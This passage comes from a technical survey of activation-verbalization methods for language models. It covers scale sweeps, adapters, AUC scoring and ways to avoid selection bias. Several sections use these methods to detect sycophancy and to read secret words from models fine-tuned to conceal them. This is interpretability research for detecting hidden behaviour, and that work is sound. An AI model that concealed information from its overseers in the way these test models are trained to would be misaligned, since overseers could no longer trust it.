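The source prompt can matter as much as the interpretation prompt. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, gave them a person's country and tastes, and tried to read the person's name from the activation. When the source prompt ended with "Their name is" and both models had learned the same facts, about a quarter of the answers contained at least part of the right name. Earlier runs without that ending scored zero. The ending probably helps because it makes the model prepare a name at the last token, where the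 vector comes from.

### When the scoring exaggerates the effect of wording

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. With a limit of 20 tokens, a wording that prompts a long introduction can push a correct answer past the cutoff. String matching can also count an accidental match as a correct answer. Li and colleagues found a case where the expected answer appeared only as part of a longer, unrelated word.

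A model that doesn't follow the instructions can seem unable to read the vector. In Chen and colleagues' test on text-based games, the model had to choose between two states. The 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat gave some other answer 27% of the time, compared with 18% for the 13B and 4% for the 70B. The smaller models scored worse overall, but all three had similar accuracy when Chen and colleagues excluded those answers.

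Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can understate what a verbalizer detects, because some verbalizers favor one answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested whether a trained verbalizer could detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from activations taken during the model's reasoning. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But verbalizers built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question, and the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" still distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases, with a ROC AUC of 0.83.

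To compute AUC, the researcher first takes the margin for each activation, the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". The model answers "Yes" when the margin is above zero. AUC ignores that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher margin than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(m₊ > m₋) + ½ · P(m₊ = m₋)

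A score of 1 means every positive case ranks above every negative one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

An invented example shows how wording can change accuracy without changing what the model has read. Suppose there are four sycophantic replies and four honest ones, and each rewording adds the same amount to every margin:

| Wording | Margins, sycophantic | Margins, honest | Accuracy | AUC |
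|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5, −1.0, −1.5, −3.2 | −2.2, −2.6, −3.6, −4.0 | 50% | 0.875 |
| First rewording (+2) | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, −1.2 | −0.2, −0.6, −1.6, −2.0 | 87.5% | 0.875 |
| Second rewording (+4.5) | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 1.3 | 2.3, 1.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 50% | 0.875 |

With the original wording, the model always answers "No", and with the second rewording it always answers "Yes", so only the first rewording appears to work when judged by accuracy. However, the eight cases rank in the same order under every wording, and the sycophantic reply has the higher margin in 14 of the 16 possible pairs.

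In practice, rewording a prompt won't shift every margin equally, and some rewordings will change the ranking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that phrasing affects AUC markedly less than it affects accuracy, which suggests that much of the effect in its yes-or-no tasks is a roughly uniform shift in the margins. The paper recommends AUC as the default measure for yes-or-no questions.

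A misleading suggestion may work similarly, by making the suggested answer more likely whatever the vector contains. That would fit the difference between common and uncommon subjects if the model favors the right answer more strongly for subjects it knows well.

AUC measures how well a verbalizer separates many labelled cases, but a user with a single activation still needs a threshold. Zero is a bad choice for a model that nearly always answers "No". The user could choose a threshold from labelled examples, or compare the activation's margin with those of many unrelated activations, using the same prompt wording. A margin of −0.5 would stand out if nearly all the others were below −2, even though the model answers "No" in every case.

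## How training changes the sensitivity

Researchers have trained both the map that prepares the vector and the model that describes it. Training either one might remove the need to tune the settings. It might also tie the results to the settings used in training, so that they look stable only until someone changes those settings.

Most published robustness figures for fine-tuned verbalizers come from training a new copy for each setting, so they show only how well training adapts to each one. They don't show what happens when a finished verbalizer receives a vector at the wrong strength, which has to be tested by changing the strength after training.

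### What an adapter learns

The simplest adapter that works well in Pepper and colleagues' experiments is the scale-and-shift map f(h) = αh + b. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scale α and the vector b, called the bias, come to 4,097 numbers to learn. Training uses pairs of a vector and a label, such as an SAE feature's decoder direction and its existing description. For each pair, the researcher sets the vector's length to 1, inserts f(h) at the placeholder and calculates how probable the frozen model finds the label:

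L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, f(h))

Here y₁ to yₙ are the label's tokens. Training adjusts α and b to reduce this loss. Pepper and colleagues compared several forms of adapter on labels that the adapters had not seen:

| Adapter | Llama, SAE features | Gemma, smaller SAE | Gemma, larger SAE | Llama, Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (vector inserted at length 1) | 4.834 | 5.382 | 5.478 | 3.858 |
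| αh | 4.543 | 5.377 | 5.454 | 3.523 |
| αh + b | 1.787 | 1.960 | 2.008 | 1.366 |
| Wh + b (W a full matrix) | 1.743 | 2.327 | 1.986 | 1.160 |

If the losses use the natural logarithm, as is usual, the first three on Llama features correspond to average probabilities of about 0.8%, 1.1% and 17% per label token. Learning one scale for all the features lowers the loss by 0.291 on Llama but only 0.005 or 0.024 on Gemma. Adding the bias lowers it by another 2.2 to 3.4. A single well-chosen scale therefore provides little of the improvement an adapter can achieve, at least by this measure.

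The loss exaggerates the difference because it is lower for descriptions worded like the labels. An untrained model that correctly describes a feature in the style of a dictionary entry still gives low probability to a label beginning "references to". Pepper and colleagues remark that the scale with the lowest loss often differs from the one with the best hit rate, so a global scale chosen by hit rate might do better than the learned one.

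They attribute about 85% of the improvement to the bias alone, but this share depends on the order in which they added the parts. They measured the scale without a bias and then with one, but they didn't measure a bias without the vector. A bias is the same for every feature, so on its own it can change the form and usual subjects of the answers but can't identify a particular feature. Once the bias makes the model answer in the right form, the scale may matter much more than a gain of 0.291 suggests.

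Hit rates give a better idea of the practical benefit. In this table, the untrained method and the adapter both keep the best of six scales for each feature, with the chosen description scored again on fresh texts:

| Source of the description | Llama 8B, Llama Scope SAEs | Llama 8B, Goodfire SAE | Llama 70B, Goodfire SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained method | 30.1% | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Existing label | 36.6% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
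| Best of existing label and five paraphrases | 41.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| αh + b, trained on the same kind of features | 46.1% | 59.2% | 66.8% |

Here the untrained method scored 16 to 23 points lower than the adapter even with its own search over scales, so scale alone doesn't explain the gap. The adapter also scored higher than the labels it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. On detection scoring, however, their best adapter for the Llama Scope features only tied with the existing labels.

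### The bias as a default answer

If the researcher inserts a vector of zeros, f(0) = b, and the model describes the bias alone. The most probable descriptions differed according to the adapter's training data:

| Model and training labels | Description when the vector is zero |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Llama Scope features | references to specific locations and their characteristics |
| Llama 8B, Goodfire features | the assistant is providing a list of options |
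| Llama 8B, Wikipedia topics | the Russian composer of the opera *Eugene Onegin* |
| Qwen 7B, Wikipedia topics | a British rock band of the 1960s |
| Qwen 14B, Wikipedia topics | the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire |

The Wikipedia adapters are more worrying because their answers to an empty vector can look like successful readings. A reader might dismiss "references to specific locations" as filler, but is less likely to dismiss an answer about one Ebola outbreak.

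Pepper and colleagues then trained an adapter on labels converted to capital letters, to separate what the bias contributes from what the vector contributes. They tested it on 1,000 features at six scales:

| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

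At low scales the bias dominates, and the model writes its descriptions in capitals, but most are too generic to match the feature. At the highest scale the vector overwhelms the bias, and the model returns to lower case and describes the features less well. It described the event-handler feature, latent 41101, correctly and in capitals at scales 1.3 and 2.1, but as a preposition at 5.5.

The adapter's formula explains this pattern. If the researcher inserts a direction u at scale s, the placeholder receives

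f(s · u) = αs · u + b

With a bias, the first block's normalisation no longer cancels the scale, because increasing s turns the vector from b towards u. The adapter in effect converts replacement into norm-matched addition, with the learned vector b in place of the placeholder's old content. If b and u are at right angles, the cosine with u is αs/√((αs)² + |b|²). If, for illustration, |b| were 2α, the cosine would be 0.24 at scale 0.5, 0.71 at scale 2 and 0.94 at scale 5.5.

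This experiment changes the scale after training. Hit rates stay within about four points of each other between scales 1.3 and 3.4, then fall by more than a third at 5.5. An adapter user therefore still has to choose a scale, but a rough choice is usually good enough.

The scale also affects how general the description is. For the Goodfire features in the 70B model, Pepper and colleagues examined the 20 features per adapter for which detection scoring and hit rate differed most on which description was best. For each of two adapters, the description with the best hit rate came from a larger scale than the one with the best detection score in 17 of the 20 features. At scale 0.5, one feature's description was about formatting patterns in programming languages, with a detection F1 of 0.95 and a hit rate of zero. At scale 1.3, it was about SIMD instructions, a specific kind of assembly code,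 with an F1 of 0.17 and a hit rate of 100%. These features were chosen as extreme cases, but they fit the idea that the bias determines more of the answer when the scale is small. A user who tunes the scale on one score may therefore be choosing how broad the description is rather than whether it is correct.

### How much a search over scales still helps

Pepper and colleagues also counted how many of six scales worked for each feature. A scale worked if at least one of ten generated texts activated the feature. With an adapter, the counts were generally higher for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and more features worked at all six scales. They say this only partly solves the sensitivity problem. Neighbouring scales on their grid differ by a factor of about 1.6, so the six cover roughly an elevenfold range. However, one activating text in ten is a lenient threshold, and a description can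 meet it at several scales while getting worse.

Their topic experiment shows the effect more directly, because it includes results with and without a search over scales. The scoring is the same as in the Qwen experiment, a text search for the right topic among about 50,000:

| Method | Right topic first, scale 1 | Right topic first, best of six | In top 100, scale 1 | In top 100, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
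| Untrained | 0.04% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 17.2% |
| Adapter Wh + b | 82.9% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.6% |

Picking topics at random would put the right one in the top 100 about 0.2% of the time. Searching over scales makes the untrained method 19 times as likely to put the right topic in the top 100, so the vector was probably much too short at scale 1. Even with the search, the untrained method's result is far below the adapter's at a single scale.

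The adapter also gains from the search, but less. At scale 1 it failed to put the right topic first in 17.1% of cases, and trying six scales recovered nearly two thirds of those. Both best-of-six columns are upper limits, because picking the best description requires knowing the right topic.

### Injection strength in fine-tuned verbalizers

Fine-tuning the describing model can achieve about as much as an adapter. Pepper and colleagues used small LoRA updates to train activation oracles on the same data as the adapter. The oracles scored 81.6% on topics at first rank, compared with the adapter's 82.9%, and had a 62.3% hit rate on Goodfire features, compared with the adapter's 59.2%.

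*Building Better Activation Oracles* tested strengths of norm-matched addition above the usual 1 on Qwen3-8B. Overall performance improved only marginally, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%. A setting can therefore have little effect on the average across many tasks and still affect whether a reader can believe the answers. The final recipe doubles the original strength.

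Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had to choose a scale for a different kind of verbalizer. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce h again. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction ĥ, and the reconstructor learns alongside it. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

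FVE = 1 − mean |h − ĥ|² / mean |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs this average and 1 for a perfect one. The researchers first fine-tune both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. Without the summaries, the verbalizer produces nonsense at first, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token embedding.

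The activation replaces the placeholder's embedding and is scaled to a fixed length, which in the open models is much greater than the length of a typical token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a long vector passes almost unchanged to the layers that can read it, though they have not studied the mechanism carefully. Their suggestion is consistent with the skip-connection argument for untrained models.

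They choose the length with a sweep that takes the answer style into account. At each scale, they fine-tune the verbalizer on the correct summaries and, separately, on randomised ones, then compare the final losses:

gap(s) = L_random(s) − L_correct(s)

They keep the scale with the largest gap. Both versions can learn how a summary usually begins and what it usually covers, but only the version with correct summaries can benefit from reading the activation. The gap therefore estimates how much information about the summary the model gets from the activation, much like the mutual information between a feature and its description. Running the same comparison on Pepper and colleagues' adapters would show how much of the drop from 4.54 to 1.79 comes from learning the style of the labels.

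*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports second-hand, without giving figures, that results in this sweep were quite sensitive to the scale. Each scale in such a sweep gets its own fine-tuned verbalizer, so this is sensitivity to a choice made before training. If this account is right, fine-tuning did not fully make up for a poor scale.

### The robustness tables in SAEVerbalizer

Meng and colleagues found much less sensitivity. They inserted SAE decoder directions into Gemma 3 27B after layer 16, where the SAE was trained, and fine-tuned all the later layers on 48,000 labelled features. They then changed one setting at a time, training a new verbalizer for each variant. The figures are percentages of agreement with the existing labels, on three sets of features kept out of training:

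| What changed | 1,000 features, ordinary filter | 200 low-numbered features, strict filter | 1,000 features, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Strength 0.01 | 18.9 | 44.5 | 16.2 |
| Strengths from 0.1 to 1 | 50.6 to 53.6 | 78.5 to 81.0 | 53.4 to 56.1 |
| Five prompt wordings | 52.2 to 53.7 | 78.0 to 81.5 | 54.4 to 56.1 |
| Four sets of token positions | 52.3 to 54.1 | 79.0 to 80.5 | 53.1 to 56.1 |
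| Interpolation, weights from 0.1 to 0.3 | 51.2 to 53.1 | 80.0 to 82.0 | 52.9 to 54.9 |

Only the strength of 0.01 clearly makes a difference. The standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 features and agreement near 50%, and about 2.8 points with 200 features and agreement near 80%. Meng and colleagues ran each variant once, so they can't separate small differences between settings from differences between training runs.

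Strength has no visible effect over a tenfold range, which is striking because at a strength of 0.1 the cosine between the new activation and the inserted direction is only about 0.10 if the direction and the old activation are at right angles. The fixed prompt probably explains why the verbalizer can still read the direction. The placeholder positions hold the same activations on every run, so the later layers can learn to ignore them and respond only to what has changed. An untrained model has had no chance to learn this. The insertion point may also help, because the layers after 16 normally receive activations from that layer. In a natural language autoencoder, the same kind of vector has to pass through the model's first layers, which might make its scale harder to choose.

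The interpolation test covers less ground than its name suggests. Instead of adding the vector to an unchanged activation, it shrinks the old activation as it adds the new one:

h′ = (1 − w) · h + w · n · v/|v|

Here n is the average norm at the placeholder positions. If h has that norm, a weight w of 0.2 gives the same direction as norm-matched addition at a strength of 0.25 (0.2/0.8), and a weight of 0.3 corresponds to a strength of about 0.43. Meng and colleagues had already found that strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 do about equally well, so the agreement between the methods is unsurprising. Full replacement would be a weight of 1, far beyond the range they tested.

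The prompt wordings are also similar. They all tell the model that the researcher is injecting something and have it complete a sentence about the result. Each verbalizer was tested with the wording it was trained on, so the table doesn't show what happens when a user rewords the prompt after training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers from Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions about activations. After this training, simple changes to a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Asking why the assistant had answered as it did gave different results from asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern.

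Insensitivity to wording can also be a fault. For comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained some models to reproduce the text before an activation and then fine-tuned them on questions. After two or three million training texts, the models ignored the question in one of the tests and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Rewording the question would presumably have left the answers just as useless.

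### Vectors unlike the training data

Stability around the trained setting need not extend to other vectors. Pepper and colleagues tested adapters trained on Wikipedia topics on SAE features:

| Method | Hit rate, Llama Scope features | Hit rate, Gemma Scope features |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1% | 28.5% |
| αh + b, trained on SAE features | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| αh + b, trained on topics | 39.3% | 17.1% |
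| Wh + b, trained on topics | 22.1% | 16.5% |

On Gemma, both topic adapters did much worse than no adapter. On Llama, the simple adapter also worked on SAE features, but the full matrix did not. More than 90% of the variation among Llama's topic vectors lies in about 200 of 4,096 dimensions, whereas the SAE features spread over nearly all of them. Training on topics therefore provides little information about how a full matrix should transform most of the directions in the SAE features. The simple adapter applies the same scale to every direction, so there is less for it to learn incorrectly.

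Training transferred better in another case. Pepper and colleagues took ordinary activations from prompts such as one about the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, where the model has to identify Plato without naming him. They generated 6,400 descriptions per prompt, from every layer and up to 20 token positions. At least one description named the missing person or thing for 91.0% of 500 prompts with the simple topic adapter, 66.4% with an adapter trained on SAE features and 56.4% with no adapter. Most descriptions missed the name, even with the topic adapter. Among prompts where at least one description succeeded both with the topic adapter and with no adapter, the name appeared in 4.26% of descriptions with the adapter and 0.38% without it. The adapter trained on SAE features often named the current word instead, probably because many SAE features represent particular words.

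Meng and colleagues' verbalizer also gave sensible answers to some unfamiliar vectors. Adding the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" produced "love of coffee". Reversing a direction for "lessons learned" produced "lesson plan", but nobody knows what a reversed SAE direction should mean, so this answer can't be checked in the same way. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the verbalizer succeeds.

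#### Activation differences

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* examines a harder case, the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's at the same token. According to the paper, these differences are probably outside the autoencoders' training distribution, because subtraction removes the component that all of a model's activations share.

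In its word-analogy tests, adding the activations for two words and subtracting the activation for a third, as in king − man + woman, gave descriptions that named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time at the word's own token. The subtracted word almost never appeared. However, two additions and one subtraction leave one copy of the shared component in place, so these vectors may still resemble ordinary activations. The results therefore may not extend to a difference between two models, which has no such copy.

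The researchers also set every vector to the same length before inserting it. This keeps the verbalizer from receiving vectors of unfamiliar length, but it discards information about how much fine-tuning changed the activation. Even a tiny change is inserted at full length and gets a full description.

One test used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, with 20 versions of each of four original models. For most versions, the descriptions named that version's secret word far more often than descriptions of other versions did. But the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned "book" for all of the versions, and "song" to a lesser extent. A researcher who tested only the version hiding "book" would have seen a high success rate, largely because the verbalizer tends to produce "book" whatever the secret word is.

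The style of the descriptions also misled an agent that used them to work out what models had been fine-tuned on. For three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on harmful advice or extreme sports, the descriptions usually opened with a label for the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent took the recurring labels for the main finding. Its conclusions earned an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for the method of Minder and colleagues, which trains no verbalizer and searches for a scale for each vector. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. Minder and colleagues' method also uses steering and the logit lens, so its higher grade can't be attributed to the scale search, but training a verbalizer gave no advantage over it on these vectors.

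Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma 3 12B. The researchers rewarded descriptions for naming the secret words of six versions and tested on seven others. With Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of the other versions' words stayed mostly below 2%, so the improvement came from reading the vectors better and not from naming common nouns more often. With Gemma, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The rate at which the Qwen verbalizer mentioned that the model was hiding something also fell, by an average of 9 percentage points across token positions.

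## Designing a sweep that does not reward luck

Because the best scale differs from vector to vector, researchers often try several settings on each vector and keep the setting with the best score. This raises the reported score even when all the settings are equally good, because they keep whichever setting happened to score highest by chance.

Suppose a method writes the same description at six scales, and half of all texts written from that description activate the feature. A researcher scores each copy on ten new texts. The scores might be 30%, 50%, 40%, 70%, 60% and 50%, so the researcher reports 70% for a description whose true hit rate is 50%. That would be a typical result. If F(k) is the probability that one copy gets at most k hits out of ten, the expected number of hits for the best copy is

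E[best] = Σ (1 − F(k)⁶), for k from 0 to 9

This comes to 6.97 hits, or about 70%. The excess grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as each candidate gets more texts:

| Identical descriptions | Expected best score, 10 texts each | Expected best score, 100 texts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 70% | 56% |
| 12 | 75% | 58% |
| 32 | 82% | 60% |

Publishing only the best of several results also raises scores outside interpretability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates this for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes. In the simulation, a developer that privately tests 20 versions of a model and publishes only the best one gains about 50 points.

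A noisy search can also pick a poor setting even when it doesn't inflate the final result. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searches two layers and five strengths, using five random questions per combination, and keeps the combination with the strongest effect that leaves the text coherent. If the final test uses different questions, the search doesn't inflate its scores, but the chosen combination may have beaten the other nine only by luck.

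### Selecting with one seed and reporting with another

Pepper and colleagues call this bias selection on noise, and their protocol for scoring SAE features removes most of it. They first set every vector's length to 1, so a given scale means the same thing for every vector in an experiment.

They then use a fixed grid of twelve scales from 0.1 to 23.3, each about 1.6 times the one before. About half of these scales are below 2.1, whereas twelve evenly spaced scales from 0 to 23.3 would include none between 0 and 2.1. Fixing the grid also stops researchers from adding scales wherever the results look promising.

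A sweep can't identify a good scale outside its grid, which may matter for Llama-3.3-70B. If the learned factor stayed near its starting value of 30, the adapter's scales of 0.5 to 5.5 correspond to vector lengths of roughly 15 to 165. The untrained method was tested only up to a length of 23.3, so part of the gap between the two methods could come from the grid's upper limit.

For each method and dataset, Pepper and colleagues next choose the six consecutive scales that work best on a small calibration subset. Otherwise, a range that suits the adapter could disadvantage the untrained method. Requiring consecutive scales leaves only seven possible choices, compared with 924 ways to pick any six from twelve, so there is little opportunity to benefit from luck. A small bias would remain if the calibration features also appeared in the test.

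The main safeguard has two phases:

1. Score all six descriptions of a feature with one random seed and keep the one with the highest score.
2. Score that description again with a different seed and report only the new score.

In the invented example, the copy that scored 70% would average 50% when rescored, because its first score was luck. Rescoring doesn't erase a real improvement. On the 70B model, choosing among an existing label and five paraphrases gave a hit rate about ten points higher after rescoring than choosing among six copies of the label, so some wordings really are better than others.

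The copies and paraphrases also give the existing labels as many candidates as the adapter has. Comparing the best of six adapter descriptions with a single label would have favoured the adapter even if its descriptions and the labels were equally good.

Scoring again with a new seed removes only the luck in which texts were sampled. The same model writes the texts both times, and the same lenient rule counts any nonzero activation as a hit, so a description that benefits from either one gets the same advantage in both scores.

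Pepper and colleagues don't rescore coverage, the share of features for which at least one text produced a hit, because they consider it much less sensitive to noise. That seems doubtful for weak descriptions. A description with a true hit rate of 2% has an 18% chance of at least one hit in ten texts, and with six such descriptions, the chance that at least one gets a hit is 70%. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. On the Goodfire features for Llama-3.1-8B, the simple adapter beat the paraphrased labels on hit rate but lost on coverage, 87.7% to 89.5%.

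The comparison of adapters across source layers also has no rescoring. One hit in four texts counted as success, so descriptions with a true hit rate of 20% would appear to succeed 59% of the time.

Even the rescored results depend on having a scorer to choose among descriptions. A user can check descriptions of an SAE feature against new texts. This isn't possible for an arbitrary activation, so the user has to rely on something like the entropy-based rule and will probably choose less well. A method's hit rate and F1 may also come from different descriptions, because the best description is chosen separately for each measure.

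Agreement between repeated answers is one signal of correctness that needs no scorer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested it on models that hide a secret word. A single answer was correct 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 80% of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement will also be high when a verbalizer tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

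### Names found somewhere in a grid

Luck can also affect the results when a researcher searches thousands of descriptions for one correct word, as in the experiment by Pepper and colleagues on two-step questions. When the model is asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, Plato is the bridge entity, the unnamed step between the book and Athens. If a description of an activation names him, the model may have represented him on the way to the answer.

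They kept only questions where Llama-3.1-8B could name the bridge entity when asked directly and could answer the full question without written reasoning. This left 5,546 questions, 12% of the dataset, from which they sampled 500. The 6,400 descriptions per question came from 32 layers and 20 token positions, with ten descriptions of each activation. A question counted as a success if any of its descriptions contained any version of the bridge entity's name. By this measure, the success rates were 91.0% for the topic adapter and 56.4% for the untrained method.

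With that many descriptions, even a very low rate of accidental matches matters. If each description has a probability q of naming the entity for some unrelated reason, and the descriptions are independent, then

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − q)⁶⁴⁰⁰

| Accidental matches | Expected number per question | Questions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 descriptions | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64 | 47% |
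| 1 in 2,660 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 99.8% |

If 1 in 10,000 descriptions matched by accident, about 47% of questions would have a match, not far below the untrained method's 56.4%. The 47% assumes that descriptions are independent, but those of the same activation tend to share mistakes, which would concentrate accidental matches in fewer questions and lower the figure somewhat.

The average match rates are better evidence. On questions where both methods succeeded, the rates of 4.26% and 0.38% amount to about 273 matching descriptions for the adapter and 24 for the untrained method. If descriptions matched by accident 1 time in 10,000, accidents couldn't explain either number. But the accidental match rate could be far higher for a famous person or a large country, and an average over questions doesn't show how much a few such names contribute.

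Pepper and colleagues also map where the matches occur. The map is blank before a certain token, which they define as the first position where the match rate exceeds 0.1%. If they apply this threshold to each question separately, one match among a position's 320 descriptions is enough to pass it, so the earlier positions are blank by definition. The blank region would then not be evidence that matches appear only once the model can infer the entity, such as Plato after reading "Republic". Marking in advance the token at which the entity becomes inferable would make it possible to test this.

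*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found regions of a dead salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability findings need testing against explicit alternative explanations. Here, the alternative is that the model would have named the injected concept whatever it was asked.

The control is therefore the match rate for a wrong entity. For each question, the researcher would take the bridge entity from another question, matched for type and fame, such as a different well-known author, and search the same 6,400 descriptions for that name. The researcher would then report the percentage of questions with at least one match, alongside the 91.0% and 56.4%. Pepper and colleagues don't report such a rate.

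Each method needs its own control rate, because an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics probably names people and places more often than a method that writes dictionary definitions. The Llama topic adapter's bias favours Russian cultural figures, so when a question's bridge entity is Turgenev, the bias alone might produce matches.

Rates for individual names are also useful, because an average over all of them can hide one that the descriptions often mention wrongly. In the secret-word test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, at least one of four descriptions mentioned "book" for 40% of the Qwen2.5-7B vectors from models hiding some other word.

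#### Earlier searches for bridge entities

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had used a similar criterion. They inserted the activation from each source layer at every possible injection layer, generated three descriptions each time, and counted the source layer as a success if any description named the bridge entity. A 32-layer model requires about 3,000 descriptions of a single token. They found the entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the question correctly. They regard results like these as lower bounds, which is valid only if accidental matches are rare. If 1 in 10,000 descriptions named the entity by accident, about 26% of cases would include at least one accidental match.

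Biran and colleagues also took activations from later layers and put them back into earlier layers while the model processed the same question. For 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had answered incorrectly, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Counting how often at least one pair produces a particular wrong answer of the same type as the right one would show how much of this success comes from the number of attempts.

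Accidental matches also distort claims about where an entity first appears, because a single early match can make it seem to appear at an earlier layer than it does. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that early-layer activations can produce random text that happens to name a common country or city, so they report their results both with and without filters. On four-step questions, the final answer first appeared in Llama 3 8B's activations for the question's subject at layer 4.6 on average. After they removed the 90% of outputs least similar to the questions, the average was 10.3.

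The main finding, that later steps can become readable before earlier ones, held with and without the filters. But similarity to the question is a poor substitute for a control rate, because the name of a frequently mentioned country may resemble a question about countries even when it appears by chance.

Even a low control rate would not rule out text inversion. If the vector carries only "the author of The Republic", the describing model can still infer the name Plato. Li and colleagues found that reconstructing the text and then answering from it matched the untrained method on half of their tasks.

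### Why the settings should vary together

It is cheaper to tune one setting at a time, but this can miss the best combination. Suppose these are the true hit rates for an invented model:

| Scale | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| 40 | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| 160 | 20% | 35% | 65% |

A researcher who compares layers at scale 10 chooses layer 2, then tunes the scale there and settles on 40, with a hit rate of 45%. The researcher misses the best combination, layer 20 at scale 160, because layer 20 looked worst at scale 10. This pattern is plausible when the inserted vector replaces the original activation, because residual stream vectors tend to be longer in deeper layers and the inserted vector may need to be longer too.

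Most of the direct evidence comes from steering, where researchers add a vector to change what a model writes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested the same set of steering strengths at layers 22 and 24 of a 2B-parameter model. Each strength was a multiple of the layer's typical activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the added vectors were about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. The text became incoherent at layer 24, and a reader who saw only the results might have concluded that the layer can't be steered.

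*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested 31 layers at three strengths each and scored 100 requests per combination. The largest strength worked best at layers 11 to 13. From layer 16 on, it was often no better than the smallest, and in the last layers it was sometimes worse. The paper therefore treats layer and strength as "a coupled choice". *AmbiSteer* (2026) chooses its layers at a fixed strength and tunes the strength afterwards. This limits tuning but could rule out a layer that would have worked at a different strength.

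The prompt template can interact with both injection layer and vector scale. The placeholder token matters only for injection after the embedding, so comparing placeholders at the embedding doesn't show how they affect results at later layers. A template for eliciting a definition may also fail at a different scale from one for getting the model to repeat a word.

### A modest design

Several parts of the following design are established practice, though mostly in steering. None of the self-interpretation experiments described so far varies scale, injection layer and template in combination, so the design as a whole is untested and inferred from their results.

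1. **Collect vectors of known meaning** and divide them into a calibration set and a test set before running anything. SAE features with activating texts are suitable, as are the topic vectors of Pepper and colleagues, which require only the model. Calibrating on a subset is their practice. That the vectors should resemble the ones the researcher eventually wants to read is an inference from how badly some adapters transferred.
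2. **Cross a few settings**, such as six scales, three injection layers and three templates, which makes 54 combinations. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for steering, with five depths and nine scales tested on 100 images reserved for selection. Adding templates to the cross is an inference.
3. **Express each scale relative to the activation norm at that layer.** *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does so because a fixed strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. This makes the grid comparable across layers, but the best relative scale may still differ.
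4. **Choose by the average over the calibration vectors**, with a rule for ties written down in advance. The radiology study broke ties by sensitivity, then accuracy, then the smaller scale.
5. **Freeze the choice and run it once on the test set**, with new texts and the same number of attempts for every method compared. Separate test data and equal attempts are established practice. Freezing one combination for all vectors is a proposal for users who can't score each description.

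Averaging across vectors makes the result depend much less on luck. Suppose all 54 combinations had a true hit rate of 50% and each was tested on ten texts per vector. Choosing the best combination separately for each vector would give an apparent hit rate of about 84%. Choosing one combination for 200 vectors would use 2,000 texts per combination, and its apparent hit rate would be only about 2.5 points too high. Measuring the chosen combination on the test set then removes that excess.

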